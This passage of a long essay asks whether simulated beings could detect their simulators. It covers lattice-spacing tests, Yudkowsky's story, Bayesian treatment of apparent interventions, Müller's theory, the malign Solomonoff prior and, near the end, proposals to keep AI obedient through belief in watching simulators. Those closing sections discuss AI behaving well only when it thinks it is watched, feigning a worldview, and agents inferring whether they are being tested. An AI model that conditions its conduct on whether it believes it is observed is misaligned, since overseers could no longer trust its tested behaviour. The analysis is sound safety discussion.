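|---|---|---|
| The program stores space as a grid | Very energetic particles behave differently along the grid's axes | Space is naturally grainy, or a field favours some directions |
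| The program rounds numbers | A quantity that should be zero is slightly off | An undiscovered effect of that size |
| The program computes detail only when somebody looks | Unobserved places leave vague or inconsistent traces | Looking disturbs the thing observed |
| The program gets random numbers from a formula | Chance events follow a hidden rule | A natural law that nobody has found |

In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) suggest that rounding could explain the cosmological constant, a very small number that affects how fast the universe expands. It could be a zero that somebody entered with too little precision. They add that nobody can test this at present.

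Simulators could save a lot of work by computing detail only on demand. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) argues that even a very advanced civilisation couldn't simulate its own past perfectly and would have to approximate. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation* reports a joke by Neil deGrasse Tyson and his co-host Chuck Nice that nothing can travel faster than light because the programmer needs time to fill in the next galaxy. Relativity already explains the speed limit through the structure of space and time, so assuming a programmer adds nothing to the prediction.

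An observer could also try to provoke an error. *Is there paradox with infinite space* suggests that inhabitants might overwhelm a computer that relies on approximate methods. They could do something that takes a lot of computation to simulate, then check whether the world still followed its laws. But the simulators could let the program run slowly until it caught up, and nobody inside would notice the delay.

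Bell's theorem limits how a hidden formula could produce the seemingly random results of quantum measurements. Measurements on pairs of distant entangled particles are so closely correlated that the formula would have to coordinate them faster than light. Aaronson considers this a very strong reason to think that quantum randomness is real. The argument seems weaker if the world is simulated, because the simulator could look up both particles in the same memory without sending anything through simulated space.

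Signs of purpose are different because they could be there from the start. Beane and colleagues mention a proposal by the physicists Stephen Hsu and Anthony Zee that a creator could have put a message in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and never have to intervene again. The main rival explanation for an apparent message is chance, combined with the observer's freedom to choose how to read the radiation. A given pattern of 20 bits has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing at a given place in random data, so an observer who tries a million places should expect to find it about once. If a simple code turned the radiation into the first thousand binary digits of π, chance would no longer be a serious explanation.

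It's harder to recognise purpose in the laws themselves. Simulators who want to save computing time would choose laws that are quick to calculate, but an observer with a Solomonoff prior expects short laws even without simulators. These expectations differ only when a law is short to state but slow to calculate. Quantum mechanics seems to be such a law, since the time an ordinary computer needs to simulate a quantum system may grow exponentially with the system's size. For human observers, this is mild evidence against a simulator saving computing time on an ordinary computer. An agent in a video game has mild evidence for such a simulator, because gravity there is a single fixed number and nothing exists beyond the walls.

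### "That Alien Message"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, imagined a much more obvious sign in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140 on today's scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one every 1,005 milliseconds. Each brightens or dims by a factor of exactly 256 within a microsecond.

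The stars are scattered around the galaxy, so light from some of them must have set out thousands of years before light from others to arrive in this order. The changes look less neatly timed through telescopes far from Earth, so whatever is responsible seems to have aimed the display at Earth.

Most people immediately call the sequence of brighter and dimmer stars a binary message, but some respected "careful thinkers" warn against this. They agree that something like intelligence is probably involved, but point out that this covers a huge range of possibilities. They suggest that things that can make stars flicker may have gone through some kind of evolution and become sensitive to intelligence. They add that anyone with that much power who just wanted to talk could have used a big flashlight. They accept that there is an unseen cause, and probably an agent, but they don't assume that its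 motives resemble their own.

The first 32 bits of the sequence differ from the next 32 in only seven places, and after 16,384 bits the sequence approximately repeats. This suggests a grid with 512 groups of 32 bits in each row. The flickering stops after about seven weeks, when Earth has received 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits. The grid looks like a picture, but neighbouring groups are more alike within a row than between adjacent rows, which wouldn't happen in an ordinary flat picture.

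After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a world of cells that change according to fixed rules. Researchers sometimes show talented students only the first 32 rows and test their ideas on the other 224, to avoid rewarding theories that merely fit the data the students have seen.

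A second grid arrives ten years later. It fits small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like what the leading automaton theories predict. A third grid shows how the movements change and requires a major revision of the theory. The fifth grid looks almost exactly as expected.

Millennia later, the frames show creatures using tentacles to move objects and make signs, apparently to teach humans to say "rock". The observers infer that the senders have badly underestimated them and probably aren't very bright themselves. They argue that these creatures evolved asexually, with occasional exchanges of genes and brain content. They also work out that the senders' physics would allow computers much more powerful than Earth's, and become reasonably certain that their own universe is a simulation running on such a computer.

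The timing of the display rules out chance as a credible explanation, but it doesn't by itself show that the senders run the universe. A powerful neighbour might be able to alter starlight on its way into the solar system and use it to send pictures of an invented world.

In another clue, which Yudkowsky calls unimportant to the story, the hardware melts whenever someone tries to build a really powerful AI. He includes it to explain why there are still human characters after seventy years. Even so, a cause that reacts to what a machine will be able to do looks much more like an agent with a purpose than like a law of nature.

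### How much a bit can teach

Yudkowsky wrote the story to answer people who say that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. Yudkowsky agrees that there is a limit but thinks it is far higher than they imagine. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of p predict a 1, and the rest predict a 0. With probability p the bit is a 1 and eliminates 1 − p, and otherwise it is a 0 and eliminates p. The average is

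p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p),

which is at most one half, when p is one half. If p is 0.01, the bit eliminates only about 2% on average.

Twenty ideally informative bits could therefore single out one of about a million equally probable hypotheses, and the first grid alone has more than four million bits. But most data is much less informative. Yudkowsky notes that an observer learns no more from a repetitive message than from its compressed version, and learns nothing about a quantity from a bit that is uncorrelated with it across the worlds the observer considers possible. In a faithful simulation that nobody disturbs, the data may fully reveal the world's laws, but it is uncorrelated with whether anybody is running that world.

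Some information is also physically impossible to obtain, however intelligent the agent. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that chaotic motion makes a vast amount of information unpredictable, and that no superintelligence could recover it.

In his boldest example, Yudkowsky argues that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, disputed this claim on the forum LessWrong in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple* (2023).

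titotal took the claim to be that the reasoner would give general relativity a decent probability after seeing one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass, and would rank Newton's theory near the top after three frames of the apple. The first few images would teach it a great deal, such as that objects exist in three dimensions, but the returns diminish quickly. The twenty-first frame of a falling apple adds little to the first twenty.

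The frames also don't show masses attracting each other, which is the evidence the reasoner most needs. In Newton's theory all masses do, but two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move closer together. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the attraction between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times as hard. To explain the fall by attraction, the reasoner would have to assume an off-screen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. A constant downward pull, or a camera on an accelerating spaceship, would fit the frames just as well. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's took far more delicate measurements, such as the bending of starlight by about 1/2,000 of a degree as it passes the Sun.

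titotal then revealed that the two example images were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity. A reasoner that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world in the pictures, but right about the world of the people who made them.

Some replies defended general relativity as a natural hypothesis. One commenter suggested it might be about as simple as Newton's theory for a mind fluent in the geometry of curved spaces. titotal objected that anyone programming a falling apple would use a constant acceleration and ignore both theories. The commenter answered that titotal was confusing laws that are quick to compute with laws that are short to state. titotal eventually accepted that relativity could be the simplest theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, but three pictures don't supply that knowledge.

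Another commenter argued that the laws make up only a small part of an explanation's length. The reasoner also needs "bridge rules" that connect the laws to its pixels, including that there is a camera, a planet and an apple. Suppose the laws take 500 bits and the bridge rules a million. Laws that made the bridge rules 10% shorter would remove 100,000 bits, so the reasoner would prefer them even if they were a hundred times as long as the true laws. Someone replied that the bridge rules might fit into a few megabytes, roughly the amount of data in the images.

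Several commenters also pointed out that a rendered image is still evidence about its makers. Something decided to produce it and show it to the reasoner, and the computer models of the apple and the grass came from somewhere. The layout of the pixels might suggest that the makers live in three-dimensional space. This seems the most useful of the replies for an agent trying to learn about its makers. The agent can learn more if the makers modelled the picture closely on their own surroundings, and it would learn very little from a screen of random dots.

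titotal seems right that three frames would not establish general relativity, but Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would be considering it. The characters in the story also have large advantages, since they already have thousands of years of mathematics and experience with their own world, and the senders are deliberately showing them another one.

### Looking for a grid in cosmic rays

Human physicists have no such message to study, so Beane and colleagues proposed looking for a specific imperfection. Physicists already simulate the strong nuclear force, which binds atomic nuclei, in boxes a few femtometres wide (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), using a grid of points in place of continuous space and time. Beane and colleagues reason that if computers keep improving, future scientists may simulate cells, people and eventually universes in the same way. They ask what the inhabitants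 of such a simulation could notice.

The proposal assumes that the grid is cubic and that the simulators use a classical computer. It also assumes that they put particles on the grid using the known method that takes the least computation, without the corrections that physicists already apply. Somebody must also have worked out how to simulate gravity and the weak nuclear force, which nobody could do with these methods in 2012.

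A grid makes a particle's energy depend on its direction. By Beane and colleagues' formula, a massless particle whose wavelength is about six times the grid spacing has about 93% of the normal energy for that wavelength if it moves along one of the grid's axes, but about 95% if it moves diagonally through the grid's cubes. If the wavelength is a hundred times as long, the two energies differ by only about three parts in a million, so only extremely energetic particles would reveal the grid.

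Cosmic rays are the most energetic particles known. In standard physics, protons above a certain energy lose some of it in collisions with the cosmic microwave background, so few reach Earth. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts this cutoff at about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts, while Beane and colleagues give 6 × 10²⁰. A grid also imposes a maximum energy, and a finer grid allows a higher maximum. Because cosmic rays reach energies near the standard cutoff, Beane and colleagues conclude that the grid spacing is at most about 10⁻¹² femtometres, which corresponds to an energy of roughly 10²⁰ electronvolts.

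If the spacing is close to that limit, the directions of the most energetic cosmic rays should form a pattern with the symmetry of a cube, but the standard cutoff hides this pattern if the spacing is much finer. Beane and colleagues also looked for effects of a grid in precise measurements of electromagnetism, but the best limit from those measurements was about 250 times weaker.

A cubic pattern would be good evidence that space has a grid, but much weaker evidence of a simulator. Beane and colleagues acknowledge that a background field with a preferred direction could also break the symmetry between directions, and they cite earlier work on space as a network of points.

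A simulation like today's also might not contain a world that anyone could inhabit. Moshe, a commenter on Aaronson's post, explains that physicists run many simulations of the strong force, none of which looks like nature, and get the physical answer by analysing them together. Aaronson replies that this might just be a detail of how a creator implements a world.

Failing to find a pattern would be very weak evidence against a simulator. If 2% of simulators used a grid coarse enough to detect, a thorough search that found nothing would lower the odds of a simulator by only 2%. Beane and colleagues think that only the very earliest simulations would lack the usual corrections. They argue that simulators with finite resources must use some non-zero grid spacing, so discovery is always possible in principle. But the simulators could choose a spacing too fine for any particle in their world to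 reveal.

Aaronson thinks physicists would have noticed such "pixels" long ago if they were real. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder goes further and argues that a grid of bits can't reproduce the symmetries of our universe. Aaronson disagrees with her in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, and recommends criticising the simulation hypothesis as unfalsifiable rather than false.

### Arguments that a simulation is impossible, or at least coherent

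*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) uses logic to argue that our universe can't be a simulation. It describes a complete theory of physics as a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving results. If such a system is consistent and can express arithmetic, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements in its language can't be proved within it. Tarski's theorem shows that the system can't define truth for its own statements, and Chaitin's shows that it can't settle statements above a certain complexity.

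Faizal and colleagues then identify some of these unprovable statements with physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They conclude that nature must contain something non-algorithmic that makes these statements true. A simulation is an algorithm and would leave this out, so they argue that the universe can't be a simulation.

In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) objects that this confuses what a theory can prove with what a program can do. Redden's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. No general method can determine whether any given pattern will settle down, but a laptop can still calculate each step. To show that nobody could simulate our universe, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that getting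 from one moment to the next requires solving an undecidable problem.

This objection seems to defeat the argument as it stands. Faizal and colleagues cite physical questions that are undecidable in general, such as whether a quantum system has a gap between its lowest energy levels. This means that no single method works for every system, but a particular system may still be easy to calculate. Wolpert adds that experiments cannot measure the undecidable properties in this literature.

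Even uncomputable laws wouldn't rule out a simulator. As Aaronson points out, the simulators' universe might allow more powerful computers than ours does. It might also have much more energy available. Vazza (2025) argues in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, from the link between information and energy, that we almost certainly don't live in a simulation, but such limits apply only to simulators whose physics resembles ours.

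Other supposed disproofs of the simulation hypothesis rely on the difficulty of particular simulation methods. The physicist David Tong lectured on one such difficulty, called fermion doubling. Some particles in nature behave differently from their mirror images, but when physicists put them on a grid, unwanted mirror-image partners appear however fine the grid is. Aaronson reports that Tong cheerfully calls the supposed refutation "clickbait". Physicists have ways around the obstacle, such as adding an extra dimension to the simulation, though nobody had proved that any of them always works. In 2017 the press also reported that a paper by Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin proved we don't live in a simulation. Aaronson rejected that conclusion in *Because you asked*.

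Wolpert argues that the idea of a simulated universe is at least coherent. He proves that a universe containing a computer able to run any program can simulate any universe whose development is computable. If its own development is also computable, it can simulate itself, including the computer that runs the simulation. The proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which allows a program to obtain and use its own description. The simulated copy contains a computer that runs another copy, and so on. Each copy lags behind the one that contains it, but its inhabitants can't tell. Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) explains that the mathematics doesn't require each level to be less powerful than the one above, as some people had assumed.

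These results assume an idealised universe in which time passes in steps, the laws are deterministic (though Wolpert describes how to add randomness), and the computer's memory can grow without limit. The last assumption is especially important for self-simulation. If a universe had a fixed, finite number of possible states, a computer that was only part of it would have fewer, and couldn't keep a separate record for every state of the whole. Wolpert explicitly doesn't claim that our universe meets these conditions, and the Santa Fe Institute notes that the work offers no experimental tests.

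Coherence also gives an observer no reason to think that a simulator exists. Aaronson argues that laws can be computable without anybody computing them, just as space can be curved without a larger space to curve in.

*A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) argues that a simulated AI can't compute certain facts about how its simulators run it, and conjectures that proving our universe is a simulation is an undecidable problem. An observer can still make progress without a proof. Yudkowsky's astronomers can't prove that anyone is sending them pictures, but it would be absurd for them to attribute four million perfectly timed flickers to chance.

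## When a strange event is evidence of an outside act

Most strange events are far less conclusive than four million timed flickers. An agent in a simulated building might find that a door has moved from the north wall to the east wall while nothing else has changed. Its conclusion should depend heavily on how likely it thought an intervention was before it saw that the door had moved.

Suppose its prior odds that a simulator intervenes in its world are 1 to a million, and that a moved door is 100 times as probable if one does. The odds become

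(1 / 1,000,000) × 100 = 1 / 10,000.

The door is good evidence of such a simulator, but the agent should remain almost certain that none exists. If its prior odds in favor of one had been 1 to 100, the same door would have raised them to even.

The factor of 100 could easily be an overestimate, because a simulator who can do anything has no obvious reason to move this door instead of turning the floor green. The factor would be right if an intervening simulator had a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving a door on any given night, and doors otherwise moved on 1 night in 100,000. It isn't enough for an agent to ask whether a simulator could have caused the event, because such a simulator could have caused any event.

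Two more moved doors would raise the odds to 1 to 100 and then to even, but only if the events are independent. They probably aren't, because the agent's memory of where things belong may be faulty. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a lasting fault that makes doors seem to move exactly as often as an intervening simulator would move them. The table shows the odds of a simulator with and without this possibility.

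| Doors that have moved | Odds of a simulator, ignoring faults | Odds of a simulator, allowing for a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 10,100 |
| 2 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 200 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 101 |
| 4 | 100 to 1 | 1 to 100 |

The first door's movement is surprising if there is no simulator. But it also makes a fault more probable, and an agent with a fault should expect more doors to move. The second door therefore multiplies the odds of a simulator by only about 50, the third by 2 and the fourth by 1.01. After that the odds stay at 1 to 100 however many doors move, because a fault predicts the same events and was 100 times as probable as a simulator to begin with. An unknown law that shifts doors from time to time would have the same effect.

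More events of the same kind therefore help the agent little. It needs an event that would be unlikely if a fault or a law were the cause. It could pick one of the building's 50 doors at random and silently ask for that door to move next. If that door does move next, the odds favoring a simulator who listens and cooperates over a fault that moves doors at random increase by a factor of up to 50. The test fails if the fault also affects the agent's memory of what it asked for.

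### Whether a simulator can ever get through

According to an argument on the forum LessWrong, simulated agents are "essentially subjectively immune" to their simulators. The simulators can change anything they like, but on this view the agents will never have good reason to think the simulators have done so.

The argument starts from the premise that an agent can't distinguish between situations in which it would have exactly the same experience. When something that looks like a message from outside appears, the agent has to consider that it might be in an unsimulated world or in any of a vast number of simulations. Somebody intervened in this particular way in only a tiny share of these situations. In the rest, the cause is another inhabitant, an alien, a quantum fluctuation, an undiscovered physical effect or the agent's own faulty construction. Simulations in which nobody intervened also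 count against the message being from outside. The simulators can't fix this by running a billion copies of the agent, because the number of copies is meaningful only from outside the simulation.

One commenter objects that the argument isn't specific to simulators. It would also imply that two people can't communicate, since some of the situations that match one person's experience don't contain the other person.

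Another reply is that simulators who think their own universe is simple should expect the people inside the simulation to be right to infer an intervention, because the intervention happens in that simple universe. If the agent favors shorter explanations, a short description of the simulators' universe may be enough to account for the simulators, their computer and the message without describing each one separately.

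The immunity argument seems right about moved doors, but it doesn't show that mundane causes are always the better explanation. Suppose an agent picks a number that would take it a century to factor, and the next morning finds the factors written on a wall. It can check them by multiplying. Simulators could have paused the world for as long as the calculation took. Chance is not a serious explanation, but a neighbour with a better computer could have found the factors, or a fault could be making wrong multiplications look right.

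If the prior probability of an intervening simulator is 1 in a million and such a simulator would cause the strange event 1 time in 100, that explanation has a weight of 1 in 100 million. If the mundane causes together have a weight of 1 in 10 billion, the simulator is 100 times more likely than they are. If the agent is so unreliable that the mundane causes have a weight of 1 in a million, they are 100 times more likely than the simulator. A badly built agent may therefore be impossible to convince, because its ability to check a message limits how convincing the message can be.

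The reply about simple universes is also incomplete, because a short description of the simulators' universe isn't enough. The explanation must also say where in that universe the agent's computer is. The agent must then weigh this longer explanation against one that describes only its own world and a mundane cause of the event. The simulators know which explanation is true, so they may overestimate how obvious it is to the agent. Still, the reply shows that the agent could in principle infer the truth.

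### Charlie and the rabbit

An intervention fails in a stranger way in the physicist Markus Müller's theory. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) treats the question "What will I experience next?" as more fundamental than "What is the world like?"

The theory has two postulates. The first is that an agent's "self state", an abstract pattern that includes its experiences and unconscious memories, completely describes the agent at a given moment. The agent isn't located in any world. The second is that each possible next self state has an objective probability, which is the one a universal method of induction would give it. In the preliminary version, a self state is a string of bits, each step adds one bit, and the method is essentially prediction with the Solomonoff prior. Müller treats the second postulate as a law of nature, not as a rule for forming beliefs.

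It may seem that an agent without a world should experience chaos. Müller's main theorem shows why it might not. Let μ be any rule for generating bits at random that a computer could follow, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Then, with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ,

P(next bit given all earlier bits) − μ(next bit given all earlier bits) → 0

as the string grows, where P is the probability in the second postulate. In other words, there is a guaranteed minimum chance that the agent's experiences will settle into those of an inhabitant of a world that works by μ. The minimum is about one in a million if K is 20, and about one in a trillion if K is 40. Simple worlds therefore have a better guarantee, and an agent can often treat itself as living in one.

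Müller then imagines a computer running a simple simulated world in which intelligent beings have evolved. The computer's owner decides to put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to the house of one of them, Charlie. The Charlie on the screen will be astonished. But according to the second postulate, what Charlie experiences next depends only on her self state, which the owner hasn't changed. Nothing in that state makes a rabbit likely, so she will probably go on living in a world without one.

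The being on the screen is now what Müller calls a "probabilistic changeling", after the creature that a demon leaves in place of a stolen child. The changeling is conscious if Charlie was, and remembers Charlie's whole life. But few of those who start out in Charlie's self state should expect to become the changeling. Müller similarly concludes that if the owner has never interfered, Charlie continues as before when the computer is switched off, because the simulation depicted her rather than sustaining her existence.

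Anyone can accept the theorem, because it is mathematics, and anyone can accept that a good reasoner in Charlie's position wouldn't expect a rabbit. But the claims that Charlie really won't see the rabbit and really will survive the shutdown depend on the two postulates, which most physicists would reject. McQueen and Müller (2026) say in *Realism about the external world* that the opposing view, that we all inhabit an external physical world, is widely held. On that view, the computer calculates Charlie's next state from her surroundings, so she sees the rabbit.

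The philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who co-wrote that paper as Müller's opponent, argues that it's unclear what the theory's probabilities are probabilities of. If a self is something extra that jumps from one state to the next, then the original Charlie leaves and there may be nobody left on the screen. If a self is only a series of connected states, McQueen thinks connecting them requires a physical world. Müller replies that the theory doesn't need selves at all. Physicists also use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean.

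McQueen also points out that a self state contains more than the agent is aware of. In one of Müller's examples, an insect's nervous system may contain signs of a table's edge that the insect hasn't noticed, and those signs make a fall probable. A rabbit inserted on a whim leaves no such signs beforehand. But if the owner had inserted an animal every spring, Charlie's memories would contain the pattern, and by Müller's rule she should expect another. Müller accepts that it can be useful to treat an agent as living in a simulation when information leaks in from outside.

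Even if Müller is right, the theory gives the changeling no reason to ignore the rabbit. The rabbit is now part of the changeling's self state, and the changeling faces the same question as the agent with the moved door.

### Priors from counting

Neither the door nor the rabbit tells an agent what its prior should have been. One way to choose a prior is to count how many agents have simulators, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did in the "simulation argument" of 2003. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, turn the argument into a formula. The simulated share of all conscious beings is

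x / (1 + x),

where x is the product of three numbers. These are the share of people who ever have access to extremely advanced computers, the share of that computing power they spend on simulating minds, and the number of minds each of them could simulate.

The third number may be very large. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard estimate that a computer with the mass of a human brain, using a billionth of the computing power physics allows, could simulate about 1.4 × 10²⁵ brains at once. If one person in a million had such a computer and used a millionth of its power to simulate minds, x would be about 14 trillion, and almost everyone would be simulated. The conclusion fails only if almost nobody reaches that stage or almost nobody who does wants to run such simulations.

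Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think the formula leaves out an important demand on computing power. Simulators have to compute the surroundings as well as the minds, and those surroundings may come to include computers on which the simulated people run their own simulations. If this happens at every level, the simulated share of minds must be smaller than the efficiency of the simulation. For example, if it takes ten real operations to carry out one simulated operation, fewer than 10% of all minds are simulated. This limit applies only if simulators let each simulation continue after its inhabitants build powerful computers, since stopping earlier would avoid most of the extra computation.

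They also note that the share is only a starting point, which an observer should adjust using evidence such as how consistent its world is. In their view, the most convincing evidence for a simulation is that humans have found no signs of alien civilisations. If simulators saved effort by simplifying everything far from Earth, aliens could not evolve there.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects to the step from "most observers are simulated" to "you are probably simulated." In one of his examples, you wake in a white room with the number 3 on your hand. A sign says that there are ten such rooms, nine of the occupants are simulated, and everyone got a random number from 1 to 10. If you believe the sign, you should be about 90% sure that you are simulated. In another example, the sign adds that all nine simulated people are squid-like creatures with tentacles. You can see that you have arms,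 so you should be almost sure that you aren't simulated.

Carlsmith thinks our situation is more like the second room. Suppose our descendants run billions of simulations of the 21st century. They won't know exactly which books are on your shelf, so none of the people they simulate will see those books. If you start with an ordinary account of the world and add these simulations to its future, you can still tell which person in the account is you.

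Carlsmith acknowledges that this feels like a cheat, but the argument can be repaired. Before looking at the shelf, you had no reason to favour an account in which the person who sees exactly these books is unsimulated over a similar one in which that person is simulated. If you give both accounts a reasonable prior, the books no longer help you decide between them. But the repaired argument relies on a judgement about which accounts are similar enough to deserve similar priors, and Carlsmith remains wary of it. You can't make that judgement by counting simulated people.

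A large number of simulated minds also doesn't imply that simulators intervene often. Suppose the argument persuades an agent that it is 90% likely to be simulated, but simulators visibly intervene in only one simulated world in a million. The prior odds of an intervening simulator are then still roughly 1 to a million, as they were for the agent with the moved door.

### Priors from simplicity

The Solomonoff prior favours short programs and doesn't give a hypothesis more weight for containing more minds. A program that picks out one of a trillion identical simulations needs about 40 extra bits, which cuts its weight by a factor of about a trillion. All the copies together therefore get about as much weight as a single simulation would. This prior at first seems to give little weight to simulators, as it did to Lem's Dobb.

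The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the opposite might be true. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in detail. The prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so its candidate explanations include programs that simulate entire universes. Some very simple universes may give rise to intelligent beings with goals. Xu guesses that it would take about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, to specify the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading off the output.

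These beings could discover that their physics is simple. They could then work out that anyone in another universe who used the Solomonoff prior would give weight to whatever a short program read from the beings' universe. If they cared about what happened in other universes, they could simulate someone who was using the prior to make an important decision, and write that person's observations where a short program would look for them. Their output would match the observations perfectly until the decision, when they could change the next prediction to get the outcome they wanted.

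To someone using the prior, this is a hypothesis that an outside agent is about to intervene. How much weight it deserves depends on its length compared with that of a direct explanation of the observations. The direct explanation has to state the laws of the observer's universe and then pick out the observer's sensors from everything else in it, such as the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The roundabout explanation starts with the 128 bits for the simple universe, but then needs fewer bits to specify which observer that universe's inhabitants chose to imitate, because they ignore dust clouds, lifeless worlds and decisions that don't matter.

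If this saves 138 bits, the roundabout explanation is ten bits shorter than the direct one and starts with about a thousand times its weight, but if it saves 118 bits, the roundabout explanation starts with about a thousandth of that weight. Xu suggests that the inhabitants would ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes because the rest use an unsuitable version of the prior, and all but one in a thousand decisions because the rest are unimportant. Together, these save only 30 to 40 bits. But Xu also guesses that describing the circumstances of an important decision made with the prior takes at least a megabyte, so the total saving could be much larger. Nobody knows how to calculate the actual saving.

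Christiano also retold the argument from inside the simple universe. Its inhabitants find that their physics is a tiny Turing machine, a kind of idealised computer that only some civilisations would think of. They take this as a clue that they exist because someone elsewhere is making predictions by considering all such machines. The clue isn't conclusive, since other simple structures could produce the same physics. They spend a small fraction of their resources trying to influence that person and never find out whether it works.

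In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen objects that these inhabitants couldn't know where to write. They can observe how their universe develops, but not which parts of it the program sends to its output. In Cohen's example, the machine has 80 output instructions with three options each, so about 10³⁸ possibilities look the same from inside. Christiano replies that the inhabitants don't have to guess correctly, because they could use many places at once, such as star-sized clumps of matter or unusually violent collisions between particles. These places need only be a more likely source of output than an ordinary camera, which nobody designed with the output in mind. Cohen answers that intelligence and effort can't give the inhabitants an advantage when they know nothing about the output rule. The two seem to disagree mainly about whether simple output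 rules favour conspicuous places.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different problem in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so the inhabitants of a computable universe can't use it or exactly simulate anyone who does. It's therefore unclear what it means for them to search for its users.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, now takes the argument more seriously but still doubts its conclusion. Wyeth used to think that an ideal reasoner who suspected a simulator would be right to do so. But this prior doesn't account for the fact that whatever uses it must be part of the world. It would assign low probability to its data coming from a robot's sensors, and might put too much weight on explanations in which someone chose those sensors. However, the argument also requires the simple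 universe to produce intelligent life fairly early, and that life to have huge computing power and a strong interest in other universes.

The hypothesis that outside agents will intervene also becomes less probable over time. Each important moment that passes without an intervention is evidence against it, just as each uneventful night is evidence against a simulator who moves doors. Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, suggests that the agents could keep restarting their simulations from a point at which nothing had gone wrong. Wyeth responds that the explanation must then also specify when the intervention happens. Wyeth guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, and that any real system would use an approximation to which the argument might not apply.

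Picking out one night from a billion takes about 30 bits, so a simplicity prior heavily penalizes the hypothesis that a simulator intervenes once, on a night like any other. An intervention on the first night of the agent's existence, or just before it makes an important decision, takes fewer bits to describe. A door moving is therefore better evidence of a simulator if it happens at such a moment, provided that faults aren't also more common then.

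### How the belief might change an AI's conduct

An AI might act on a belief in simulators without any strange event to support it. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) describes a possibility that Bostrom calls "anthropic capture", in which an AI with modest goals that thinks it may well be in a simulation behaves in the way it expects its simulators to reward. Suppose it could gain 5 units of whatever it values by breaking a rule, but expects a simulator to take away 1,000 units if it does. It should obey if it thinks the chance of such a simulator is above 0.5%, even if it probably isn't being watched.

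This works only if the AI is right about what its simulators want. Habdank contrasts Bostrom's suggestion with the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people who might be living in a simulation should live more for today, try to be more entertaining and care less about others. A simulator who wants entertainment may reward very different behaviour from one who is testing for honesty.

Habdank's own proposal, "Simulation Theology", would give the AI a specific account of what the simulators want. It says that our universe is a simulation they run to produce training data from human lives, much as engineers use virtual worlds to train robots. The simulators see everything and would end the simulation, and the AI with it, if humanity died out or stopped producing useful data. Coerced or uniform lives would produce poor data, so the AI would also have a reason to protect people's freedom and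 variety. Habdank offers this as a hypothesis about what would make an AI behave well, not as a claim about reality, and proposes experiments to test whether the purpose, the threat and the observer improve behavior more together than separately.

Habdank acknowledges that an AI might act in line with the worldview without believing it. A capable AI could also accept that it is simulated but doubt the rest of the worldview. If events in the simulation always follow its laws, observation gives the AI no reason to think that a simulator who values humanity is more likely than one who wants to see what an AI does when it thinks it can misbehave without consequences.

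## What language-model agents conclude about the people outside their environment

Language-model agents already have to work out whether a real person is behind a particular message, and what that person is trying to do. Such an agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run programs or send messages. People built its environment, but it receives only text, which might come from a customer, a tester or a program that makes up replies. Unlike Lem's personoids, it doesn't have to discover that people exist, because it learned from an enormous amount of text by and about them.

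Whether somebody is testing the agent is a separate question from whether the people it deals with are real, though the two are easy to confuse. All four combinations of answers are possible.

| | The people it deals with are real | The people it deals with are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody is testing it** | A test with open internet access, in which it writes to a stranger | A made-up company whose staff are other programs |
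| **Nobody is testing it** | Ordinary work for a customer | A role-playing game that a customer asked for |

An agent can therefore be right that it is in a test and still harm a real person outside it, because it thinks that person is part of the test.

### Cues that give a simulation away

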